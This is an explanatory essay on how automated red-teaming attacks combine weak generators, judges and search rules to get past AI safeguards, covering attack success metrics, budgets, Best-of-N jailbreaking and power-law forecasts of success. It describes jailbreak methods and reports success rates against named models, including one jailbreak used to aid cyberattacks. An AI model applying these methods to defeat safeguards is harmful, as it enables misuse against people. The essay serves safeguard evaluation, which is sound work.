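# How Weak Components Combine into Strong Automated Attacks on AI Safeguards

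## Safeguards and the parts of an automated attack

Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI model from helping with harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, or having a team watch accounts for signs of misuse. Testers attack these safeguards to find out where they fail, which is called red teaming. Much of this work is now done by software that writes the attacks, sends them, grades the answers and tries again.

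Automated attack software usually combines several simple parts. One language model proposes prompts, sometimes with random changes, another grades the responses, and a search rule keeps the prompts that scored highest. Under what conditions can this combination get past a safeguard that would stop each part alone? If it can, how much does an evaluator learn from testing the safeguard against one attacker model at a time?

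### From request to answer

The easiest way to lay out the safeguards is to follow a request through them.

The first safeguard an automated attack meets is access control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes access safeguards, which keep a threat actor from reaching the system, from system safeguards, which keep someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of it. A third category, maintenance safeguards, keeps both effective over time. Access control can mean checking who a customer is or reserving the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users.

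A request that gets in may then pass through an input classifier, a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes two versions. In the simple one, the developer asks an ordinary language model whether the text is harmful. The other is a custom-trained model, which takes longer to build but costs less to run at scale.

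The model itself has safeguards in its weights, the numbers set during training. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, though a user can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, refusal training changes the model's behavior but not its underlying capabilities. Many attacks exploit this, because the model still has the knowledge and different wording may bring it out.

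More checks run while the model writes its answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each word. When the pattern looks dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and blocks it if so. An output classifier similarly checks the text of the answer. Slower systems look for patterns across many conversations, human reviewers read some of what the automatic systems flag, and the provider can act against an account. By September 2026, judgements about accounts also affected the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that look higher-risk.

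The target of an attack is the model or deployed system whose safeguards are under test, so it is important to know exactly which one the tester attacked. OpenAI ran its own jailbreak evaluation of GPT-5.6 on the model without the production classifiers, so the result describes only one layer of safeguards. The same model may also have different safeguards for different customers, so *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing each major deployment configuration and not just each model. According to the report, most evaluations today focus on model-level safeguards and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release.

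Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to safeguard. An attacker who runs one privately avoids the developer's classifiers and account checks, so only the model's safety training remains. That training may be easy to undo. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough.

### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a target to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, and each study sets its own threshold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation FAR.AI, sets the threshold at 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one of five domains.

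Universal jailbreaks get most of the attention because an attacker can find one and reuse it on every turn. OpenAI's threat model assumes that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, so finding a new jailbreak for each turn soon becomes too expensive. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models.

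On the attacking side, a generator is any source of candidate attacks, such as a set of templates, a random mutation or a language model. A language model used this way is usually called an attacker model. A judge is a model or classifier that scores whether the target's answer is harmful. A composite attacker combines generators, judges and a search rule into one procedure.

Judges can be too strict or too generous. Timm and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it passed three automatic scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. On 600 answers labelled by people, this judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so their counts are probably too low. If the judge used in a search is too generous, the search will drift towards attempts that the judge wrongly accepts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini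 and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which the attack succeeds, and the two shares can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 requests 50 times, and 100 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 60 of the requests. The attack success rate is then 60% by request and 2% by attempt. In published work, Timm and colleagues count requests, while OpenAI counts attempts when it tests GPT-5.6 with its in-house automated attacker.

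Neither figure means much without the budget, which is the number of queries or the amount of computation, money or time the attacker may use. With five tries per request instead of 50, the 60% in the example would almost certainly be lower. OpenAI states its budget in computation, as more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues estimate a cost in dollars. Nasr and colleagues assume a large budget and do not try to minimise it, because they are testing whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break.

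### What the attacker can see

How quickly an attack improves depends a good deal on what the attacker can see of the target model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access to output scores can't see the model's internals but can see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An attacker with generation-only access sees only the final text, as an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does.

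Seeing a target's output probabilities can help an attacker when the target refuses. Suppose twenty prompts all get the same one-line refusal. An attacker who sees only the text learns that all twenty failed, while one who sees the probabilities may notice that one prompt made the refusal slightly less likely, and can start again from that prompt.

White-box access made attacks on image classifiers more effective still, but it helps less than expected against language models. Text is made of discrete words, and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in ways that gradient calculations do not predict. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based methods unreliable. These methods are also slow, and a well-known one makes about 256,000 queries to produce a single short string. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly, which do not require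 the model's weights.

### The four-step loop

Most adaptive attacks on language models run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues divide into four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the promising ones, and update the method that produces the next batch.

This example follows one candidate prompt through the attack loop. The target refuses a harmful request outright. The judge scores replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, and a score of at least 0.8 counts as success. The generator proposes twenty rewordings of the request, including candidate 7. The attacker sends candidate 7 to the target, which declines but adds some general background, and the judge scores the reply at 0.3. Nearly all the others get 0. The search rule selects the best four, including candidate 7. In the update step, the attacker stores these four with their scores and the target's replies,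 and shows them to the generator when asking for twenty more. A few of the new prompts are variations on candidate 7, and one of those scores 0.5.

None of the 20 attempts in the first round succeeded, and a tester who recorded only successes might have stopped there. The loop scored every reply, which gave it a better starting point for the next round. If every reply had been a flat refusal, though, all 20 scores would have been 0 and the selection would have been random.

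The update step changes different things in different types of attack. In a search, it changes the pool of stored candidates and the prompt that the generator sees. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, it adjusts the attacker model's own weights so that the model produces more prompts like the ones that scored well. Gradient methods, which need the target model's weights, edit the input itself piece by piece. Human red teamers follow the same loop when they read the reply and think of a better prompt. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not robust if any adaptive version of the loop defeats it, and they support the claim by breaking twelve published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%.

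Simpler attacks use only some of the steps.

| Attack | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static template | A person wrote the wording in advance | Once, to record the result | No | No |
| Single rewriting model | A model rewords each request | Once per rewording, to record the result | At most, the tester keeps a rewording that worked | No |
| Full search | A generator builds new candidates from earlier ones | After every reply, to steer the search | The best candidates survive | The pool, the prompt or the generator changes |

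An attack that uses a rewriting model is static if the model never receives the target's reply, because the attack is complete before the target answers. People tend to misclassify this case because the rewriting model looks like an intelligent opponent. Timm and colleagues draw the same distinction, and they also class a scripted follow-up message as static if it is sent regardless of the target's reply.

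An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies or is designed to defeat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues use a stricter definition, which excludes a generic search that the tester takes off the shelf, runs on a small budget and never fits to the defence. Their standard seems right for declaring a defence sound, but the broader definition is useful because it distinguishes a generic search, which learns from replies, from a template, which cannot.

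Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their July 2026 tests because running a separate search against the live target for every combination would have cost too much. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, but warned that this did not guarantee security. In early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave pointed to a universal jailbreak that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks.

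### Where automated red teaming came from

Automated attacks are now a normal part of releasing a model. OpenAI said in July 2026 that it would keep running them against GPT-5.6 throughout deployment, and it ran new rounds against the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, using its latest in-house attacker models. Nasr and colleagues still rated expert humans the most effective attackers in late 2025, but human testing is expensive at scale and testers vary in skill.

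The cost of human testing was already a complaint in 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind set out to automate the testing in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Until then, testers had mostly relied on people to write test questions or the templates behind them, which limited the number and variety of failures they could find. Human testers also overlook things. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages, and the company admitted to a "critical oversight" for that specific attack.

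Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier with 1.4 billion parameters to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies to half a million questions, or 3.7%. For comparison, they used a set of 2,598 human-written questions.

This first version only proposed and scored. Perez and colleagues then added selection by showing the generator some of its earlier questions, favoring those that had worked, and the rate of offensive replies rose. Finally, they added the update step by training the generator with reinforcement learning on the classifier's scores. The most aggressive version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but about 78% of its questions contained the same word, so a tester would have learned more about the chatbot's other failings from the weaker generators.

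Perez and colleagues combined a question generator and a classifier into an attack, though neither component seemed strong on its own. Only about 2.3% of the original generator's questions were themselves offensive, and the classifier could not write questions.

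## When a combination is stronger than its parts

The generator that Perez and colleagues trained drew offensive replies far more often than the untrained one. This does not by itself show that the combination is stronger than its parts, because the trained generator had already put many questions to the chatbot during training, and those are not counted in its success rate. To measure what the combination added, a tester would have to let the untrained generator ask the same total number of questions and then compare the results.

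### The equal-budget definition

A fair comparison tests the composite attacker and each of its parts on the same target and the same set of harmful requests, giving each the same budget. The composite is stronger than its parts at that budget if it succeeds on a larger share of the requests than the best part does. Its gain is the difference between those two shares.

A composite is stronger than its parts if it beats each component given the same total budget. If it sends 60 prompts from one generator and 40 from another, it has to beat each generator sending 100 alone. A judge or a search rule writes no prompts and scores zero alone, so in practice the composite has to beat the best generator. The same judge should grade the composite and the generator, and it should be independent of the judge that steered the search.

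Which of two attacks is stronger can depend on how many calls to the target are allowed, so any comparison needs to state that limit. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran eleven published attacks under the same call limits. Against one target model, a search steered by a language model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for simple random variation. Within 100 calls, random variation succeeded on 96.0% and the steered search on 91.5%.

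It also needs a unit. He and colleagues use calls to the target, because every attack without access to the model's internals has to make them, providers limit them, and a tester can count them. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the computation that the target, the attacker model and the judge use, because two attacks with the same number of queries can differ in computation by orders of magnitude. The objection to a single total is that its parts are not interchangeable. Computation on the attacker's own machine does not risk a ban, for example, and outsiders can only estimate how much a closed model uses. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of research, tracks queries, computation and elapsed time separately. That seems the safest practice, since a combined attack can look efficient on one measure by using much more of another.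 None of the model-driven attacks that He and colleagues re-tested was efficient in both target calls and attacker-model calls.

### What goes wrong without equal budgets

This problem also affects research on teams of cooperating language models. Developers often compare a team, which may make dozens of model calls, with one model answering once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which the team beat the single answer and the study also reported results for a single model sampled repeatedly. In 53 of them, the team did no better than the repeatedly sampled model.

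One of the audited studies had five models answer a question and then debate it. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote among the debaters' five opening answers, given before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Sampling five answers and taking a vote added about 7.6 points, and the debate then lost 3.1 of them.

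Budgets are rarely exactly equal, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a rule for unequal ones. A comparison can show that a combination improves on a baseline only if the baseline's budget was at least as large, and can rule out an improvement only if the baseline's budget was no larger. The vote among opening answers beat the debate with a smaller budget, so in that study the debate showed no gain over the vote.

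Other equal-budget tests mostly find small effects. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team and a single agent with the same number of model calls differed by 1.5 points, well within chance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) held the amount of reasoning text equal and found that one agent matched or beat five team designs, unless something impaired its use of the context. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, reports gains of 1.3 and 2.7 points for two team designs over repeated sampling at comparable computation.

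These question-answering results probably understate what an attacker can gain, because a question-answering system has to commit to one answer, while an attacker may send every attempt and needs only one to work. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) used a test of software repairs to measure how much is lost by committing to one answer. A single attempt by a small model solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%, but the system had to choose one without seeing the hidden tests, and its choice was correct on 76.4%.

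### More attempts

The simplest way for a combination to gain strength is to try more often. If a generator has a 2% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Under the equal-budget definition, this gives a composite no advantage, because the generator alone would also get the 50 tries. The exception is when a component cannot benefit from more tries. A fixed template gives the same result every time if the target always answers the same prompt the same way, and He and colleagues treat such an attack as finished once it has used each of its templates. Suppose the template works on 10% of requests, random changes to the template have a 2% chance per try of working on each of the others, and random changes to the bare request never work. With 50 tries, the template alone still works on 10% of requests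 and random changes alone work on none, but together they work on about 67%.

More tries help only where the generator has some chance of success. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the cases where it has none blind spots. When they raised the number of repair attempts from eight to sixteen, the share of tasks with at least one correct repair rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Some of the remaining failures may have been bad luck rather than blind spots.

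### Wider coverage

One generator may succeed on requests where another fails. Suppose three generators each succeed on a different 5% of requests, and repeating a generator on the same request doesn't help. With three tries per request, the composite uses each generator once and succeeds on 15% of requests, while any one of them alone stays at 5%. The composite also beats a single generator that succeeds on 10% of requests, provided three tries raise that rate only slightly. If the three original generators all succeed on the same 5%, the composite reaches only 5% and wastes two thirds of its tries.

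The share of requests on which every generator fails limits this kind of gain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls this share β and notes that no method of choosing among the generators' answers can succeed more than 1 − β of the time. In the example, β is 85%, so the limit is 15%.

Testers might hope to estimate β by checking how much the generators overlap two at a time. Chen proves that this can't work in general, and three generators are enough to see why. Divide the requests into four equal groups and compare two arrangements:

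| Group of requests | Who succeeds, arrangement 1 | Who succeeds, arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A only | A and B |
| 2 | B only | A and C |
| 3 | C only | B and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | Nobody |

In both arrangements, each generator succeeds on half the requests, and any two generators both succeed on a quarter of all requests. But the three together cover every request in arrangement 1 and only 75% in arrangement 2.

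Real models seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. All 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small count, and the test did not involve attacks, but the result is a reason to measure joint failures directly rather than assume that ten attacker models cover much more than two. Chen concludes that gains come from models that fail on different questions, and that adding more models is not enough.

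An attacker has an advantage over a question-answering system that sends each question to a single model, because the attacker can try the generators in turn and see which one worked. This takes only a few more calls. The question-answering system must guess in advance which model will be right, and the routing methods that Chen tried captured almost none of the possible gain.

### Step-by-step feedback

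Coverage adds up successes that the parts could already achieve. Feedback can produce successes that were practically out of reach for all of them.

Suppose an attack needs four particular changes to a prompt, and a random generator produces each of them once in 100 tries. If all four must appear in the same try, the search takes an average of 100⁴, or 100 million, tries. If a judge can detect each change when it appears, and the search keeps that change while looking for the next, it takes about 100 tries per change, or 400 in all. With a budget of 1,000 tries, the generator alone succeeds in about 1 in 100,000 searches, while the generator with a judge and a rule for keeping progress succeeds in about 99% of them.

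The economist Herbert Simon made the same calculation with a safe in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and opening it blindly takes about fifty billion billion tries. If each dial clicks at the right setting, it takes about 500. This saving assumes that the burglar can hear the clicks and that turning one dial does not disturb the others. Simon's argument was mainly about evolution, and he warned in a footnote that the example may exaggerate the saving there.

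In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for language models that reason in steps. If a model gets each of L steps right with probability α, its chance of getting the whole chain right may be as low as α^L, which shrinks exponentially as the chain grows. A checker that recognises correct steps lets the system retry one step at a time, so the number of attempts grows only roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The proof requires that each step can be checked from what came before and that every correct beginning has a correct continuation.

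Attacks can break both conditions. Suppose the target gives the same flat refusal until all four changes are in place. The attacker can't tell when a single change is right, so the search is back to 100 million tries. Something like this may already happen. In tests by He and colleagues, a search that chooses its next strategy based on the target's replies succeeded on about nine requests in ten against one family of models, but on fewer than four in ten against another family, whose refusals were highly uniform. The uniform refusals are the suggested explanation, though the two families also differ in other ways.

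Changes can also interfere with each other. Suppose an attack needs four changes to succeed. The first raises the judge's score from 0 to 0.3, but adding any one or two of the others lowers it to 0.1. A search that keeps only improvements finds the first change in about 100 tries, then rejects every candidate that adds only one or two more. It has to find the other three at once, which takes about a million tries. Keeping some lower-scoring candidates would help, but only if the search had a way to choose the right ones.

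*Odds Law* (2026) shows how repeated verdicts from an unreliable judge can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one candidate in 100 is real progress, so the odds are 1 to 99. A judge accepts 80% of real progress and 20% of everything else, so each acceptance multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. After one acceptance the candidate is only 4% likely to be real progress, but after five it is 91% likely. This requires the five verdicts to have independent errors, which is hard to achieve if they come from the same model. If a judge accepts both kinds of candidate equally often, each acceptance multiplies the odds by 1, so repetition doesn't help.

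Sunkaraneni and colleagues found cases where a judge that preferred the wrong candidates made the system worse than having no judge. They also improved a system just by letting the judge read the surrounding code, which raised its share of the possible gain from a fixed set of proposals from 24% to 40%. For an evaluator, this means that a weak result may come from a weak judge, even when the generator has already produced the candidates the search needed.

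One way to check whether a system keeps its progress is to compare continuing a run with starting a new one. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a project on writing software with machine-checked proofs, a group of agents divided a task into subgoals and shared their results. Giving extra calls to one copy of this system worked better than starting a second, independent copy, up to about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls.

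### Complementary abilities

Generators with complementary abilities can contribute different steps of the same successful attack, even if none of them could complete a single request alone.

Suppose an attack has two steps and the search can check each one separately. Generator A succeeds at the first step in half its tries and at the second in one try out of 1,000. Generator B has the opposite success rates. Either generator alone needs about 1,002 tries on average, nearly all of them on its weaker step. Together they need about four if the search uses the better generator for each step, or about eight if the better one is unknown and the search runs both every time. With a budget of 20 tries, either generator alone has less than a 2% chance of completing both steps, while the pair almost always succeeds.

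Both sides of this comparison have feedback, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of abilities. The ceiling of 1 − β does not apply either, because the composite builds an attack that no member proposed. Balcan and colleagues' proof covers this case, since it requires only that at least one generator has a reasonable chance of producing a correct continuation at each step. Their example is a problem that needs calculus, then a proof by induction, then a geometric argument, with a different specialist for each. Experiments that divide a harmful task between two models depend on the same effect.

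The gain disappears if B can only continue from its own first step. B then can't use A's step, and the pair can do no more than each could alone. The gain also depends on someone being able to check A's step before B uses it. If only the finished attack can be tested, both steps have to succeed in the same attempt. That is still easy when each step succeeds 50% of the time, but ten such steps would take about a thousand attempts.

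### The comparison with boosting

*The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) proves a famous machine learning theorem about making a strong whole from weak parts. It concerns programs that learn to label examples yes or no. A strong learner can reach any accuracy short of perfection, with high probability and in reasonable time, while a weak learner only has to do slightly better than random guessing. The theorem is that a class of labelling rules is weakly learnable if and only if it is strongly learnable. The proof includes a method for turning a weak learner into a strong one, and the general technique is called boosting.

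The method runs the weak learner three times. The first run uses the original data and produces a rule with error rate a. The second uses data reweighted so that the first rule is right only half the time, which forces the learner to find something new. The third uses only examples on which the first two rules disagree. A majority vote of the three rules has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³. Starting from 40%, one round reduces the error to 35.2%, and applying the construction to its own output three more times reduces it to 28.4%, 19.7% and then 10.1%.

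The reweighting is essential. Schapire cites an earlier argument against running one learner many times and taking a vote. The theorem also requires the weak learner to beat chance on every possible weighting of the examples, including one that puts nearly all the weight on the hardest. If the weighting is fixed in advance, the theorem fails, and a program can learn some classes of rules weakly but not strongly.

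Attack generators do not meet this condition. A generator that succeeds on 10% of requests has a success rate of zero if the tester puts all the weight on the other 90%. Random guessing gets yes-or-no labels right half the time under any weighting, but random text has no such baseline against a target that refuses everything.

Applying the condition to a whole set of generators does not repair the analogy, because the condition then assumes what the evaluation was supposed to find out. Suppose that for every weighting of the requests, some generator in the set succeeds on at least 5% of the weight. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory that *Of Dice and Games* (2024) uses to extend boosting, then implies that some random mixture of the generators has at least a 5% chance on every request. A hundred independent tries from that mixture would succeed on each request more than 99% of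 the time. But one permitted weighting puts all the weight on a single request, so the condition already assumes that some generator can succeed on each request.

Boosting also relies on correct labels for every training example and a labelling rule that stays fixed while the algorithm learns. An attacker's judge may be wrong, and a provider can close the attacker's account halfway through. The results of Sunkaraneni and colleagues and of Balcan and colleagues are closer to an attack, because they describe systems in which a selector or checker filters proposals from fixed models. These results still assume that some proposal is useful and that the system can recognise it, so whether a given set of weak generators can break a given safeguard has to be tested by experiment.

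### Hard cases

If one language model is called 1,000 times and every call is a fresh request for a prompt, the system has a single component that already has the whole budget, so the results can't be credited to a combination. If the same model also grades the replies, and software keeps the best prompts, the system does have parts, because the parts are jobs and one model can do several of them. The fair comparison is then with the model writing prompts under the same limit without seeing any grades. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi instead counts a model that keeps revising its own work as a single agent, which makes sense for measuring teamwork. For attacks, distinguishing static from adaptive systems is more useful, so a tester who reports using "one attacker model" should say whether it saw the target's replies.

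A strong model in a trivial wrapper, such as a script that adds a standard opening line, might succeed on 61 of 100 requests, compared with 60 for the model alone. The composite is strictly stronger on this sample, but a difference of one request is well within chance, and nearly all the strength comes from the model. The size of the gain and its uncertainty therefore matter more here than whether the composite is stronger. An extra part may also weaken an attack. When He and colleagues removed parts from one composite attack, with a limit of 20 target calls per request, the full version usually did better, but against one target the attack did better with a part missing.

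A combination is hardest to compare fairly with its parts when a person has picked the parts. Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations on the same requests, at ten calls per request each, and publishes the best one as a ten-call attack. The search took 200 calls per request, so a fair comparison gives each component 200 as well. The winner's score may also be partly due to luck, so the researcher should choose the combination on one set of requests and measure it on another. If the attack then works on new requests or new targets, its users can spread the search calls over many uses, and it becomes reasonable to report a low number of calls per use.

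Often the person picks parts that worked in the past instead of running such a search. Simon treated previous experience as a second source of guidance in problem solving, alongside feedback from the problem itself. Using experience also takes effort that is hard to include in a budget. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the work of writing templates by hand. A tester can at least state who chose the parts, how long it took, and whether that person had already seen the target's replies. If so, the person was part of the search, and the person and the software produced the result together.

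## Many cheap attempts without feedback

The simplest composite attacker has one weak generator, a judge that checks each reply, and a rule to stop at the first success. It doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. At an equal budget it can't outperform its own generator, but it shows how much a larger budget alone can improve a weak generator's results. A search with feedback has to do better than that to be worth the added effort.

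### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that each attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. For small p, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of success, and 3/p attempts give about 95%.

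The formula describes a single request with a fixed p, but a test set contains many requests, some much harder than others. The table compares three hypothetical test sets, each with an average p of 0.5%. In the first, every request has p = 0.5%. In the second, half the requests have p = 1% and half have p = 0. In the third, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1%.

| Attempts per request | All equal | Half at 1%, half at 0 | Spread evenly from 0 to 1% |
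|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 99% |

A tester who stopped at ten attempts could not tell the three sets apart. By 1,000 attempts, the second set has levelled off at 50%, because no number of attempts succeeds when p is zero.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. The success rate flattens in a similar way. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rate would have reached 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Either some cases were much harder than others or the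 attempts tended to fail together.

### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of repetition without feedback. The researchers made small random changes to the text of 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 altered versions of each request to eight models. A language model graded the replies, and people reviewed every reply it flagged as a jailbreak.

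Those models are now old, but repetition had a large effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unchanged. With random changes, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. The success rate reached at least 50% on all eight models.

Both the repetition and the random changes mattered. On three leading models, 500 altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repeats of the original wording. The researchers found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. Successful text prompts worked only about 30% of the time when sent again. Most of these successes were closer to chance results than to the reusable universal jailbreaks that worry developers most.

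Hughes and colleagues also combined repeated attempts with a fixed passage placed in front of every request. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the passage alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. Random changes alone needed about 6,000 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate. Adding the passage reduced that number to 274, a drop of about 95%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the passage makes each attempt longer and the researchers needed earlier successful jailbreaks to build it.

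The success rates also followed a regular curve. If ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, −log(ASR) was close to the power law aN^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore divided −log(ASR) by about the same factor. When success is high, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the share of requests still unbroken.

### Where the power law comes from

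This result seems odd at first because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), who included several of the Best-of-N researchers, reexamined the data and found this exponential decline on each request and a power law only in the average across requests.

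This happens because p varies between requests. After n attempts, the attack has probably broken the requests with p well above 1/n and probably not broken those with p well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/n. In the evenly spread test set from the table, 10% of requests have p below 0.1%, and 10% remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, 1% remain unbroken.

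To derive the general result, suppose that near zero the density of requests with success chance p is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. A smaller b means relatively more of the very hard requests. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ times this density. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and substituting u = np gives

average failure rate ≈ C·n^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·n^(−b)

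The integral runs from zero to infinity, and its value, Γ(b), does not depend on n, so failures fall as a power law in n with exponent b. Ten times as many attempts cut failures by a factor of ten when b = 1, but only halve them when b = 0.3.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a density of this shape near zero. This explains why Llama 3 8B was the only model in the Best-of-N data that did not fit a power law. The attack broke it on every request within the budget, so there was no long tail of very hard requests, and the attack's failure rate fell faster than any power law.

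### Forecasting large budgets from small tests

When the success rate rises along a regular curve as attempts increase, a tester can estimate how often an attacker with more attempts would succeed. Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted success rates for text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But for models where the final success rate was high, the predictions were consistently too low, so they understated the risk.

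*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) instead estimates the spread of p directly. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The failure rate at N attempts is then roughly the failure rate at n attempts multiplied by (n/N)^α, where α comes from the fitted distribution and corresponds to b. If 40% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 13% should still fail after 1,000. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

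Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. In Biroli's model, which fits test results from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rises slowly as the number of attempts grows. A forecast that holds the exponent fixed would underestimate success over many attempts, which may be why the Best-of-N predictions were too low.

A second dispute is whether growth eventually becomes exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding a prompt injection changes growth from slow polynomial to exponential. Biroli argues that this change could result from the limited number of requests in the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once n is well past 1/p for that request, the remaining failures disappear exponentially, whatever the curve looked like before. These forecasts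 extend ten to a hundred times beyond their data, and any further extrapolation is a guess.

### Measurements from 2026

Repeating a harmful request without changing its wording can be enough to get a harmful answer from some models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests in their original wording. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 answers per request with ordinary randomness, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

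An automatic judge scored these answers. If it mistook just one safe answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, those errors alone would mark 63% of requests as broken. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on that model's answers.

Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also propose a shortcut for testers who have the model's weights. They make an unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the unsafe one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

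Recent commercial models resist fixed attacks much better. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), about 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises produced 80 jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17% of attempts) and 17 of Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). If p were 0.04% for every request, 1,000 attempts at each would jailbreak the model on about a third of them, but the 17 successes may all come from a few easy requests.

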